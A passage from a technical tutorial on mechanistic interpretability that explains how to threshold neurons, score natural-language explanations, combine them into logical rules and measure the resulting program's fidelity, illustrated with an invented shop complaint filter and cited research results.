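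The simulator's answers also need their own threshold. Suppose it rates from 0 to 10 how active n1 should be. Even if the ratings correlate highly with the real activations, the author can't infer from this whether a rating of 4 means "active", because correlation stays the same when all the ratings are doubled or shifted. She has to calibrate the ratings, for instance by recording n1's real activations on 200 messages and choosing the rating above which n1 usually exceeds its threshold. With a yes-or-no question, she can use the probability that the scoring model gives to "yes" as the rating.

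The predicate's sensitivity is the share of the neuron's active inputs on which the predicate is true, and its specificity is the share of the neuron's inactive inputs on which the predicate is false. Lowering the cut-off raises sensitivity and lowers specificity.

A simulator with high sensitivity and specificity can still give a poor predicate when the neuron is rarely active. Say n1 is active on 50 of 1,000 messages, and the simulator has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 96%. It correctly predicts 45 of the 50 activations, but it also predicts activity on 4% of the other 950 messages, which is 38 false alarms. Only 45 of its 83 positive predictions are right, a precision of 54%. If the author had tested the explanation on equal numbers of active and inactive messages, precision would have appeared to be about 96%. The problem grows when a researcher simulates thousands of units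 at once.

### Which scores to trust

In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) compared 18 scores that researchers use or could use to measure how well an explanation fits a neuron. They started with an explanation that fits, changed the labels that mark which inputs it covers, and checked whether the score went down. In the missing labels test, they removed half of the covered inputs, as if the explanation were too specific, like "dog" for a neuron that responds to all pets. In the extra labels test, they doubled the number of covered inputs by adding random ones, as if the explanation were too general, like "animal" for the same neuron.

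The effect is easy to calculate for n1, which is active on 50 of 1,000 messages.

| Explanation of n1 | Sensitivity | Precision | Accuracy | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True on exactly the 50 active messages | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| True on only 25 of them | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.975 | 0.50 |
| True on the 50 and on 50 others | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.50 |

The extra labels don't lower sensitivity (also called recall), and the missing ones don't lower precision. Accuracy changes little in either case because the neuron is inactive on most of the 1,000 messages, and those are easy to get right. An explanation that is never true would also have an accuracy of 0.95. IoU falls by half in both cases.

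Oikarinen and colleagues ran both tests on real vision and language models, and a score passed only if it dropped for more than 90% of neurons in each test. Five scores passed: correlation, cosine similarity, the F1-score (which combines precision and sensitivity), IoU, and AUPRC, the area under the curve of precision against sensitivity as the cut-off varies. Those that failed included a common method in which people see the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly and judge whether the explanation fits, which measures only sensitivity. Scores based on generated inputs are biased the other way, towards explanations that are too specific, and the activation rates of Ji and colleagues probably are too.

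Correlation failed when the researchers calculated it as OpenAI had, on a mixture of top-activating and random texts. It then detected the extra labels for only 60% of neurons, compared with almost all under uniform sampling. Oikarinen and colleagues think this is why an audit of GPT-4's high-scoring explanations found so many wrong predictions. In another test, on neurons whose true concept they knew, ordinary correlation ranked correct explanations above incorrect ones better than any other score did, and the mixed-sample version was among the worst.

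As Oikarinen and colleagues say, passing the tests is a minimum requirement. The tests compare explanations of a single neuron, and an IoU of 0.5 can still mean something different for a neuron that fires rarely than for one that fires often.

### Whether a score holds on new inputs

Even a good score is measured on one probing dataset, so it may differ from the score on all inputs of the same kind. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, calculate how large the difference can be. They call an explanation faithful if its concept is highly similar to the neuron over all those inputs. This sense of the word is narrower than the one used for programs, which concerns the computation behind the output.

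Their bound treats the search for an explanation like the training of a classifier. A search over many candidate concepts will favour some that fit the sample by luck, so the margin of error has to grow with the number of candidates. For accuracy, with probability at least 1 − δ, the measured and true scores of every candidate differ by at most

√( ln(2·|C| / δ) / (2n) )

where |C| is the number of candidates and n the number of inputs. With 1,000 concepts, 10,000 inputs and δ = 0.05, the margin is 0.023. For IoU, the relevant n is only the number of inputs on which the neuron is active or the concept is present. If that is 100 of the 10,000, the margin is ten times as large, 0.23, which is wide enough to make many rankings of explanations meaningless.

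Accuracy thus has the smallest margin of error of the scores studied, although it is one of the worst at telling good explanations from bad ones. In a simulation of a concept present in one input out of 1,000, sensitivity had much larger errors than precision and IoU.

The bound requires a finite list of candidate explanations, so it works well for formulas. The number of formulas is enormous, but the bound depends on it only through its logarithm. Three-concept formulas over 1,000 concepts would widen the margin by about 60%. A language model can write any sentence, so its explanations don't come from a finite list. The simple solution is to score the finished explanation on inputs that weren't used to write it. There is then only one candidate, and the margin for 100 relevant inputs falls from 0.23 to 0.14.

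Yan and colleagues also test whether a neuron's explanation would change with a different dataset. They draw 100 new datasets by sampling from the original with replacement, explain the neuron on each, and report the smallest set of most frequent concepts that covers at least 95 of the 100 results. For ResNet-50, a method that compares the locations of concepts and activations gave more stable explanations than one that matches whole images to words. If the list of concepts contains the right one and it beats the others by a fixed margin, they can bound the probability that the reported set includes it. A program's author could treat a large set, such as one with six concepts, as a warning that the neuron would be risky to use as a predicate.

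Neither guarantee extends to inputs of a new kind. Yan and colleagues motivate their work with a chest X-ray neuron that supposedly detects cloudy lungs but in fact responds to a hospital's markings. If the markings and the illness always occur together in the data, the explanation "cloudy lungs" would get a high score and pass both checks, and the error would appear only at another hospital. Finding it earlier requires a causal test. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* reports that even GPT-4's most confident explanations did badly in such tests.

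### Weak activations and missing concepts

Most pipelines build an explanation from the inputs that activate a neuron most. Paulo and colleagues found that this gives concise explanations that fit those inputs well but fail on the rest of the neuron's activity. Sampling evenly across the whole range of activations can instead make the explanation too vague to be useful. For a program, it seems best to sample inputs from the whole range above the chosen threshold and to show the explainer inputs just below it, since the predicate has to separate these two groups.

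The examples that activate a neuron most strongly also don't show which concepts switch it off. Suppose a neuron adds 2 when a message mentions a refund, subtracts 3 when the writer gives thanks, and outputs 0 if the sum is negative. Its strongest examples all mention a refund without giving thanks. Most messages contain no thanks, so a reader wouldn't notice the absence and would explain the neuron as "mentions a refund". The simulator would then predict that the neuron is active on "Thanks for the refund", where the sum is −1 and the activation is 0.

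Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, say that a neuron encodes the absence of a concept if adding the concept to an input lowers its activation. To find such concepts, they look at the inputs that give the neuron its lowest values, instead of its highest, before the activation function. The thankful refund message and a question about opening hours both give 0 after the activation function, but −1 and 0 before it. A plain thank-you note gives −3 before it, which suggests that thanks switch the neuron off.

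They tested for encoded absences in three image classifiers by pasting a small patch into a corner of each of the 100 images that activated a unit most. In VGG19, the average activation was 2.98 without a patch, 2.68 with a random patch, and 0.94 with a patch from the images that activated the unit least. The other two networks showed the same pattern. In ResNet-50, channels important for one class often responded to features of that class and were suppressed by features of a similar class. For example, parts of Leonbergers, another breed of dog, suppressed a channel for Border Collies.

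The NOT in Mu and Andreas's formulas does not identify concepts that suppress the neuron. Hesse and colleagues pasted in patches showing the concept after the NOT, and the activation fell no further than with random patches (2.51 against 2.53 in VGG19). A formula like "water AND NOT blue" means that the neuron's active regions rarely overlap with blue ones, which may be true even if blue has no effect on the neuron. The NOT can still give correct predictions on ordinary images, but it is unreliable for predicting the effect of edits or for choosing what to add to an image to switch the neuron off.

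A model can also be biased by the absence of a feature, and a program should expose this. Hesse and colleagues trained a classifier on skin images in which every benign case had a coloured patch beside it, then applied a standard correction to stop the model from using the patch as evidence for "benign". The model still classified only 17% of malignant cases with an added patch correctly, because it had learned to treat a missing patch as evidence for "malignant". Correcting for the absence as well raised this to 43%. If a program's explanations came only from the examples that activate each neuron most strongly, its predicate for a neuron with this bias might be "irregular dark spot" instead of "irregular dark spot AND NOT coloured patch", and an auditor would have no reason to suspect the patches.

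## Combining neuron predictions with logical operators

Once the chosen neurons have thresholds and explanations, each input can be written as a row of yes-or-no values, one per neuron. The author still needs a rule that predicts the output from this row. For the shop's three-neuron filter, she can read the rule off the weights because only those neurons feed the score, and they feed it directly. In most networks, many other neurons also contribute, so she has to learn the rule from examples.

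### From on/off patterns to a formula

She starts by running the network on a few thousand inputs. For each one, she records which of the chosen neurons are above their thresholds and what the network outputs. In the filter, three patterns of (n1, n2, n3) lead to a flag: (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 0). Each pattern becomes an AND that mentions every neuron, and OR joins the ANDs:

(n1 AND NOT n2 AND NOT n3) OR (NOT n1 AND n2 AND NOT n3) OR (n1 AND n2 AND NOT n3)

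This formula is correct but longer than it needs to be. The first and third ANDs differ only in n2, so they merge into "n1 AND NOT n3". The second and third differ only in n1, so they merge into "n2 AND NOT n3". *ERIC* (Townsend, Kasioumis and Inakoshi, 2020) uses this merging step to simplify the rules it extracts from image classifiers. If a pattern sometimes gets a flag and sometimes doesn't, the most accurate formula predicts whichever outcome is more common for that pattern.

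Real records rarely contain every possible pattern. Geng and colleagues give an example with four predicates and five inputs of one class. The inputs have only the patterns (1, 1, 1, 1), (1, 1, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 0, 1), so the formula has three AND clauses and is false for (1, 1, 0, 0), although no input tested that case. For their tweet classifier, they started with 15 predicates per class, which allow 32,768 patterns, but the whole dataset has only about 5,000 tweets. A formula that lists the recorded patterns is therefore close to a lookup table, and it is false for any pattern that first appears in a new input. It also doesn't account for the other classes, whose inputs may have the same patterns.

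Geng and colleagues therefore use a decision tree to shorten the formula. A tree learner tries each predicate as the first question, keeps the one that best separates the outputs, and repeats this within each branch. If the filter's eight patterns are equally common, the best first question is whether n3 is on. None of the four patterns with n3 on is flagged, while three of the four with n3 off are. Starting with n1 would separate the outputs less well, with two of four patterns flagged when n1 is on and one of four when it is off. Each path that ends in a flag gives one AND clause, here "NOT n3 AND n1" and "NOT n3 AND NOT n1 AND n2".

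On the tweets, this shortened the ANDs from 15 predicates to fewer than five on average, and few of the remaining predicates were negated. The rules for the last layer still contained 114 ANDs across the four emotions, with more than 500 conditions in total. However, the top AND for sadness decided most cases of that class.

Shortening a formula also means guessing about patterns missing from the data. If no input from another class has the pattern (1, 1, 0, 0), the tree may stop at "p1 AND p2", which is true for that pattern. Such guesses can only be checked on inputs that the tree learner didn't see. Townsend and colleagues allow at most five levels of questions and stop splitting when a branch would hold less than 1% of its parent's examples. Deeper trees agreed with their network more often but produced longer programs.

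### Operators inside an explanation and between neurons

A program can contain an OR inside a neuron's explanation, such as "mentions a refund OR mentions a replacement" for n1, or in the aggregation rule, such as "n1 OR n2". The first OR describes what switches one neuron on, so the program's author checks it against n1's recorded activations. The second describes how the output depends on several neurons, so the author checks it by putting the neurons' real on/off values into the rule and comparing the result with the network's output. Within an explanation for a language model's neuron, operators may also join a condition on an earlier word with one on the current word, or require that a word be absent.

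Geng and colleagues keep the two levels apart, so they can swap in a better explanation without learning the rule again.

Substituting the explanations into the rule gives a single formula about messages, but the formula doesn't show how the network is built. Suppose one filter has a refund neuron and a thanks neuron and flags a message if the first is on and the second is off. Another filter has a single neuron that is on when a message mentions a refund without thanks, and it flags a message whenever that neuron is on. Substitution gives "refund AND NOT thanks" for both. But switching off the thanks neuron makes the first filter flag a refund request that includes thanks, while the second filter has no thanks neuron to switch off.

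### Choosing the aggregation

Rule sets and decision trees are still the most common forms of explanation in the studies that Stan and colleagues reviewed, but other forms suit some networks better. All six forms in this table give the correct result for each of the filter's eight on/off patterns.

| Aggregation | The filter in this form | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND, OR, NOT | (n1 AND NOT n3) OR (n2 AND NOT n3) | Each AND is a complete reason for a flag | Counting takes very many ANDs |
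| At least M of N | at least 3 of: NOT n3, NOT n3, n1, n2 | Counts many weak signs briefly | Gives every condition equal weight unless the list repeats one |
| Decision tree | n3 on? If not, n1 on? If not, n2 on? | Each input follows one path | May repeat questions on several branches |
| Rules with exceptions | flag if n1 or n2, unless n3 | Short when there are few exceptions | Each rule makes sense only with its exceptions |
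| Graded logic | min(max(n1, n2), 1 − n3) above 0.5 | Uses the strength of an activation | A second reason adds nothing once the first is at full strength |
| Weighted sum | 2·n1 + 2·n2 − 4·n3 above 1 | Resembles what the layer computes | Gives a total without separate reasons |

Rules that count active neurons are much shorter as weighted sums than as ANDs and ORs. "At least 5 of these 10 neurons are active" needs an AND for every choice of five neurons, which makes 252 ANDs with 1,260 conditions. The weighted sum is one line: p1 + p2 + … + p10 ≥ 5. Odense and d'Avila Garcez (2020), in *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks*, describe an M-of-N rule like this one as a simple neuron with equal weights and a threshold of M. Even so, they measure how hard a rule is to read by its length in disjunctive normal form (an OR of ANDs), which is M times the number of ways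 to choose M conditions from N. This seems to overstate the difficulty of counting rules, which people can understand without writing them out.

The search for an M-of-N rule sorts a neuron's inputs by the size of their weights and puts a NOT before those with negative weights. It then tests every value of M on the first input, the first two, the first three and so on. For n inputs, this takes about n² tests, which avoids searching all 2ⁿ subsets. Because it adds inputs only in order of weight, the search can miss the best rule if some inputs are strongly correlated. For one neuron in an image network, the most accurate rule was 5-of-13. The error was 1.7 times as high with a 3-of-4 rule and about five times as high with a single input.

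An ordinary M-of-N rule can't reproduce the filter. "At least 2 of NOT n3, n1 and n2" matches it on seven of the eight patterns but wrongly flags (1, 1, 1), where n3, the thanks neuron, should outweigh the other two. Listing NOT n3 twice and requiring three conditions corrects this by giving n3 twice the weight of each other neuron.

Weighted sums also cannot reproduce some formulas, such as "(a AND b) OR (c AND d)". The weights of a and b would together have to exceed the cut-off, and so would those of c and d. But the weights of a and c together must not exceed it, and neither must those of b and d. The four weights would then have to total both more than twice the cut-off and at most twice the cut-off, which is impossible. A tree can express the formula, but it has to test c and d in two places, once for inputs without a and once for inputs with a but without b.

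Rules with exceptions are useful when one neuron, n3 for example, can override several others. A formula in disjunctive normal form (DNF) repeats NOT n3 in every AND, but a rule with an exception needs "unless n3" only once. FOLD-SE-M, a rule learner that researchers often use with image classifiers, produces programs made of rules with exceptions.

Graded logic replaces true and false with numbers from 0 to 1. One common version uses the minimum for AND and the maximum for OR. Another uses the product for AND and A + B − A·B for OR. Both use 1 − A for NOT A. In *From MLPs to Logic*, Alsowail, Ho and Mackie use the product version to rebuild extracted rules as a network. They fitted a decision tree to a network that classifies breast tumours and turned the tree's paths into 14 rules. The rules had an accuracy of 0.89, compared with 0.94 for the network. They point out that the rules match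 the tree exactly, but the tree only approximates the network.

The graded operators don't carry information about strength here, because each condition tests whether a measurement exceeds a threshold and returns exactly 0 or 1. For these values, the product formulas give the same results as ordinary AND and OR. The graded form is convenient mainly because it fits the tools for training networks.

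Models that rely on truth values between true and false can fail when converted to readable formulas. *Logic of Hypotheses* (2025) compares several such models on 3×3 grids of handwritten digits that stand for X, O and blank. One of them, DLN, failed once its graded operations were converted to ordinary logic. Anyone who uses graded logic should therefore test the readable formula as well as the graded model.

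### What thresholds discard

The formula "(n1 OR n2) AND NOT n3" can't always match the filter when activations vary by degree. Suppose n3 is 0.5 on messages with only faint thanks. If n1 is on and n2 is off, the score is 2 − 2 − 1 = −1 and the filter doesn't flag the message. If n1 and n2 are both on, the score is 4 − 2 − 1 = 1 and the filter flags it. The formula flags neither message if the threshold counts 0.5 as active, and flags both if it counts 0.5 as inactive.

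Given its weights, the filter flags a message with only one of n1 and n2 on if n3 is below 0.25, and a message with both on if n3 is below 0.75. No single threshold on n3 fits both cases. A threshold of 0.25 misses messages with both on and an n3 between 0.25 and 0.75, while a threshold of 0.75 wrongly flags messages with only one on and an n3 in that range.

Graded logic doesn't solve this. For both messages, the minimum-maximum version gives min(1, 0.5) = 0.5, and the product version gives 1 × 0.5 = 0.5. Once n1 is fully on, the OR is already at its maximum, so n2 can't offset the faint thanks as it does in the sum. Two thresholds do solve it, as long as n1 and n2 are either fully on or off:

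((n1 OR n2) AND NOT (n3 ≥ 0.25)) OR (n1 AND n2 AND NOT (n3 ≥ 0.75))

The author then needs one predicate for any thanks and another for strong thanks, and a simulator has to distinguish the two. Similarly, Odense and d'Avila Garcez choose a separate set of input thresholds for each neuron they explain, so one input neuron can have different thresholds in different rules.

Researchers disagree about how much accuracy thresholding loses in practice. Padalkar, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Interpretability and Accuracy in Neuro-Symbolic Rule Extraction Using Class-Specific Sparse Filters*, argue that thresholding after training is the root cause of the accuracy that rule programs lose on image classifiers. To reduce this drop, they assign a few filters to each class and add a training penalty that pushes those filters' outputs towards 1 on images of their class and the other filters'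 outputs towards 0, so rounding the outputs afterwards changes them little. Their rule sets came within 3% of the original network's accuracy on average. However, the method requires training the network to suit the program, so it doesn't help an auditor who has to explain a network already in use.

*Analyzing the Performance of Multilayer Neural Networks for Object Recognition* (2014) thresholded the responses of an image network, replacing positive ones with 1 and all others with 0, then trained a linear classifier on the results. Performance hardly fell, and for the fully connected layers it was nearly identical. *On Learning Expand-and-Sparsify Representations* (2026) found that restricting units to 0 and 1 reduced accuracy by about 0.4 percentage points in layers where many units were active at once, but not in layers where only a few were, which favours using sparse latents as predicates.

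These results are compatible because a linear classifier keeps a weight for every unit, while a rule program has a few predicates and no weights. Some of the loss that Padalkar and colleagues attribute to thresholds may therefore come from the short rules. One can separate these two sources of loss by fitting a weighted sum to the real activations of the chosen neurons, another to their on/off values, and finally a short formula. The drop from the first to the second is the loss from binarisation, and the drop from the second to the third is the loss from the logical form.

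Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *CRISP*, made a similar comparison to separate binarisation loss from explanation error. They studied a network whose last hidden layer has 256 neurons. On handwritten digits, the network was 98.98% accurate with that layer's real activations, and exactly as accurate with only their signs, because its output layer takes the sign of each input anyway. When they instead predicted each neuron's sign from the image, using a separate set of logical rules for each neuron, accuracy fell to 84.68%, so all of the loss in this network comes from explanation error.

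### How errors spread through the operators

When a simulator supplies the predicates, some will be wrong, and the operators determine how often these errors change the output. Suppose each predicate of the filter has a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9, and errors are independent. The program should flag a message that activates only n1. "n1 OR n2" is true unless the simulator misses n1 and correctly predicts that n2 is inactive, so its probability is 1 − 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.82. The simulator must also predict that n3 is inactive, which has probability 0.9, so the program flags the message with probability 0.82 × 0.9 = 0.738.

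| Neurons that are really on | Correct verdict | Probability that the program is right |
|---|---|---|
| none | no flag | 0.829 |
| n1 or n2 alone | flag | 0.738 |
| n1 and n2 | flag | 0.864 |
| n3 alone | no flag | 0.962 |
| n3 and one other | no flag | 0.836 |
| all three | no flag | 0.808 |

The program is least reliable on a plain refund request, where it is right less often than any of its three predicates is. It does better when n1 and n2 are both on because the simulator only has to detect one of them. When all three are off, two predicates can each cause a false positive.

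When complaints are rare, most flags are false alarms, as with rarely active neurons. If 900 of 1,000 messages activate no neuron and 100 activate only n1, about 154 of the program's 228 flags are wrong. Its fidelity is 82%, while a program that never flags anything would get 90%.

Longer formulas are less reliable. An AND of five such predicates is true only 33% of the time when all five neurons are on (0.8⁵), and an OR of ten stays false only 35% of the time when all ten are off (0.9¹⁰). Counting rules tolerate more errors. "At least 3 of 5" is right 94% of the time when all five neurons are on and 99% when all five are off, but it is weaker near its cut-off and is right only 59% of the time when exactly three are on. A NOT swaps the two kinds of error, so failing to detect n3 causes a false flag, and detecting n3 when it is off hides a complaint.

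A sum can tolerate many wrong inputs. Chan and colleagues' rules predicted 84% of the digit network's signs correctly, so about 40 of the 256 inputs to the output layer were wrong for each image. The network still classified 85% of the images correctly. Each wrong sign shifts every class score up or down by a fixed amount, so some of the errors cancel out. If errors are independent, five predicates with the same accuracy, joined by AND, would all be right only 43% of the time. A sum also fails when too many inputs are wrong. On handwritten Japanese characters, the rules predicted 74% of the signs correctly, and accuracy fell from 96.93% to 58.80%. Always guessing each neuron's more common sign would be right 61% to 74% of the time, depending on the dataset.

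Prediction errors for different neurons often coincide, because one language model simulates all the neurons and tends to make mistakes on the same messages. These correlated errors can make the same formula less accurate on some inputs and more accurate on others. Suppose the model misses n1 and n2 on the same messages. When both are on, a correct prediction for one can no longer make up for a miss on the other, so the program is right with probability 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, instead of 0.864 under independence. If the false alarms for n1 and n2 also coincide, fewer messages have a false alarm, and the program is right on messages that activate nothing with probability 0.91, instead of 0.829 under independence.

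A correlation can also involve a negated neuron. Sarcastic complaints such as "Thanks a lot for the broken lamp" are rare, so a simulator that switches n3 on for all of them will still have a high specificity for n3, but the program will miss every one. Separate scores for each neuron can't show this, so the program's author has to simulate all the chosen neurons on the same new messages and count how often the resulting pattern gives the right output.

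Errors grow further when rules for one layer feed rules for the next. Townsend and colleagues wrote rules for one convolutional layer and then added earlier layers one at a time, up to six. As they added layers, accuracy fell and program length grew exponentially. Odense and d'Avila Garcez avoided this by giving the rules for each layer the network's real activations from the layer before. For a program over a few neurons, it seems best to use a single step of logic between the predicates and the output, even if the neurons come from several layers.

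### Whether the network itself uses logic

Some networks compute logical formulas by design. *Learning Accurate and Interpretable Decision Rule Sets from Neural Networks* (2021) describes a network with yes-or-no inputs in which each neuron is an AND and the output is an OR. The bias adjusts to the weights so that a neuron switches on only if all its conditions hold, and inputs with a weight of zero drop out of the rule. The network can therefore be written exactly as a DNF formula. *Symbolic Rule Extraction from Attention Guided Sparse Representations in Vision Transformers* trains an image model's final units to be sparse and nearly binary, then uses rules over them as the last layer. The rules were 5.14% more accurate than the standard model, but they are part of a new classifier and don't explain the old one.

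An ordinary layer adds up weighted inputs, so it computes logic only under certain conditions. The filter computes logic when its activations are nearly on or off. The formula is exact if every activation is between 0 and 1 and less than 1/6 away from 0 or 1. This limit comes from the case of a refund request where n1 is slightly below 1 and n3 is slightly above 0.

The function applied after the sum can also make a unit act as a logical operator. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives examples using ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0. Each unit receives x, the sum of two signals that are each 0 or 1. A unit that outputs ReLU(x − 1) computes AND, one that outputs 1 − ReLU(1 − x) computes OR, and one that outputs ReLU(x) passes on the sum.

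They looked for AND, OR and plain sums in GPT-2 small with activation patching in two directions. Patching a single connection from an altered sentence into a normal one disrupts an AND, which needs all its inputs, but hardly affects an OR. Patching a single connection from the normal sentence into the altered one can switch on an OR but not an AND. The inputs of a plain sum show an effect in both directions. The results of removing inputs fitted this classification. Removing two inputs of an AND did about as much damage as removing one, removing one input of an OR did little, and removing two inputs of a sum did much more damage than removing one.

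Their results support both views of logical form. They found genuine ANDs and ORs. ANDs usually joined components that do different jobs, while ORs joined components that do the same job and can replace one another. But the sums contributed most to the output. The connections ran between attention heads and whole feed-forward layers, so the results provide little evidence about single neurons. The method can mistake sums for ANDs or ORs if the two interventions yield circuits of different sizes.

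Logic may describe the verdict well even where it describes the score badly. When n1 and n2 are on and n3 is off, the filter's score is 3. Switching off n1 lowers the score to 1, but the filter still flags the message, so the verdict behaves like an OR even though the score behaves like a sum. A logical program is reasonable for predicting the verdict if few inputs have scores near the cut-off. It is a poor description of how confident the network is, or of a hidden layer that passes its exact values to later layers.

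Odense and d'Avila Garcez found a similar divide in small image networks. For the output layer, rules that used as few as 3 of 128 neurons often agreed with the network on more than 99% of inputs. Each rule covers only one class, so in a ten-class task a rule that is always false would agree on about 90%. In the hidden layers, they often found no rule that was both short and accurate. They think many inputs are individually too weak to include in a rule but together have a significant effect. When they trained the earlier layers separately to reconstruct images, no rule of any length accurately described even the output layer.

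A rule learner returns a formula for whatever data it gets, so the author can't rely on it to reveal any of these problems. One warning sign is a formula that the layer couldn't compute. Suppose she extracts "(a AND b) OR (c AND d)" for a network in which all four neurons feed directly into a single output score. No weighted sum of four on/off values can produce this formula, so the network must be using either the exact strengths of the activations or other neurons that the program leaves out.

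## Measuring how well the program predicts the network's output

A rule that fits the recorded on/off patterns may still fail on new messages, so the author has to test the finished program on inputs not used to build it. She first fixes everything that can change a prediction: the neurons and their thresholds, the explanations, the simulator and its cut-offs, and the rule. Then she collects new messages, runs the network and the program on each one, and counts how often their outputs agree.

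The messages used to test the program must not have been used in any step of building it. Oikarinen and colleagues ask for this when scoring an explanation, and it applies equally to choosing neurons, calibrating the simulator and learning the rule. If the person building the program sees a low score, changes the rule and measures again on the same messages, those messages have helped build the program, and she needs a fresh set for the score she reports.

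A report of fidelity should also give accuracy, program size and compute. Geng and colleagues give all four, and their results on the MAGIC benchmark show why. Their program agreed with the network on 90.8% of inputs, had six AND clauses and took 17 seconds to extract. An older method, ECLAIRE, took 240 seconds to extract a program with 392 clauses that agreed on 87.4% of inputs. The two programs have similar fidelity, but the second is too long for anyone to read. When a language model simulates the neurons, its predictions take most of the compute. Simulating 20 neurons on 1,000 messages takes 20,000 predictions. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, needed about 327 million to simulate one layer's 32,768 latents on 10,000 texts.

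### When the network almost always answers "no"

Suppose the shop tests three programs on 1,000 new messages, of which its filter flags 100. These numbers are invented.

| Program | Filter's flags matched (of 100) | False flags (of 900) | Fidelity | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never flags | 0 | 0 | 90% | 0 |
| Program A | 80 | 50 | 93% | 0.66 |
| Program B | 90 | 110 | 88% | 0.54 |

Program A's 93% fidelity looks like a small improvement over the 90% of the program that never flags anything. Splitting fidelity by the network's answer shows that program A matches 80% of the network's flags and 94% of its other verdicts, while the constant program matches none of the flags and all of the other verdicts. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, lists fidelity per class as a measure for imbalanced data like this.

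Cohen's kappa, the last column, puts the correction for chance into one number:

kappa = (agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Program A flags 13% of messages and the filter flags 10%. If their verdicts were unrelated, both would flag 0.13 × 0.10 = 1.3% of messages and neither would flag 0.87 × 0.90 = 78.3%, so chance alone would give 79.6% agreement. Kappa is then (0.93 − 0.796) / (1 − 0.796) = 0.66. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

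Program B has a lower fidelity than the constant program but a much higher kappa, and it is clearly more useful to someone who wants to know what triggers a flag. No single score can determine whether B is better than A, because that depends on whether a missed flag or a false one does more harm.

The figure for the rare answer is also the least certain. With 1,000 messages, the margin of error on program A's 93% is less than two percentage points. The 80% comes from only 100 messages, so the true value could plausibly be between 72% and 88%. The author can narrow this range by collecting extra flagged messages, as long as she weights flagged messages by how often they normally occur when she calculates overall fidelity.

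### Probabilities and loss

Agreement on the answer ignores how confident the network is. After "The parents", a language model might give "are" a probability of 0.9 and "is" 0.1, while the program gives 0.6 and 0.4. Both prefer "are", but the program is much less certain. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures this difference, weighting each word by the model's own probability:

0.9 × ln(0.9 / 0.6) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 / 0.4) = 0.23

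It is 0 only when the two sets of probabilities are identical.

Correlation is a looser test than R², the share of the variation in the network's output that the program accounts for. Say the network gives "are" the probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 on three inputs, and the program gives 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. The correlation is perfect because the program's values rise in step with the network's. But the first two are too high by 0.4 and 0.2, so the program's squared errors add up to 0.20. Always predicting the network's average of 0.5 would give 0.18, so R² = 1 − 0.20/0.18 = −0.11. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) uses R² as its fidelity measure and also treats a negative value as worse than predicting a constant.

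Researchers who put simulated activations back into a running language model often report its loss, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and 0.25 gives 1.39. Loss measures how well the model predicts the text, so it is closer to accuracy than to fidelity. A substitution that improves the prediction of one token and worsens another can leave the average loss unchanged. Paulo and Belrose avoid this cancellation by reporting the median absolute change.

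Some researchers require a program to pass several tests at once. In *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models*, Biloš, Wilson and colleagues (2026) looked for simple rules that reproduce three networks, each of which fills in missing labels in a table from the rows that have labels. They accepted a rule if its probabilities correlated with the network's at 0.85 or more, its accuracy was within three percentage points of the network's, its kappa on held-out data was at least 0.8, and it survived an intervention on the network. The best rule for one network, Mitra, failed because it missed the network's accuracy by 4.5 points, despite a correlation of 0.89. The researchers call the cut-offs conventional, and moving the first two slightly did not change their conclusions. A similar rule for another of the networks had an average correlation of 0.93 on two-class tasks but 0.80 on ten-class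 tasks, so a score on a yes-or-no question is weak evidence of how well the same approach would do with ten answers.

### Baselines

Always giving the same answer is the easiest baseline to beat, but programs sometimes do little better. Geng and colleagues report that C5.0, a standard rule learner, returned a single rule that agreed with the network 53% of the time on a benchmark where the class depends on a combination of inputs.

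A harder baseline is a simple model that learns to predict the network's output without using any neurons, such as a decision tree over the words in a message. It should learn from the network's outputs instead of the true labels. *Metafeatures-based Rule-Extraction for Classifiers on Behavioral and Textual Data* (2020) points out that this can raise its fidelity substantially. On the other three of Geng and colleagues' benchmarks, C5.0 agreed with the network on 85% to 89% of inputs, and their neuron program on 91% to 93%. Using neurons added only about three to five points of fidelity, though C5.0 needed roughly four to ten times as many clauses. If a word-based tree is as accurate and as short as the program, the shop doesn't need the neuron explanations to predict the filter's output, only to learn how the filter works inside.

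The third baseline tests the choice of neurons by comparing them with, say, 100 random sets of the same size from the same layers. Each random set gets its own newly learned thresholds and rule, because reusing those of the chosen neurons would make the random sets look worse than they are. Random units can do surprisingly well. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders with some of their parts held at or near random values. These scored 0.87 for how well explanations fitted their latents, while fully trained autoencoders scored 0.90. In a test of editing the model through its latents, they scored 0.73 and the fully trained ones 0.72.

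The last baseline keeps the rule but gives each neuron the wrong explanation. If fidelity hardly changes, the explanations contribute little, and the score probably comes from the simulator's cut-offs, which fix how often each predicate is true. *CoSy* (2024) tests its method for scoring neuron explanations in this way. For 50 output neurons, the true labels got high scores and randomly chosen explanations got low ones. The wrong explanations should come from neurons outside the program, because swapping the explanations of n1 and n2 in the shop's rule, "(n1 OR n2) AND NOT n3", would not change any verdict.

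### Finding where the error comes from

A low score doesn't show which part of the program causes the errors. To find out, a researcher can score several versions on the same messages, starting with one that uses the neurons' real activations and replacing those step by step with what the program uses. In an invented example, a shop's larger filter flags 100 of 1,000 messages.

| Version | Filter's flags matched (of 100) | False flags (of 900) | Fidelity | Kappa |
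|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activations, fitted readout | 92 | 12 | 98.0% | 0.89 |
| Real on/off values, rule | 84 | 24 | 96.0% | 0.79 |
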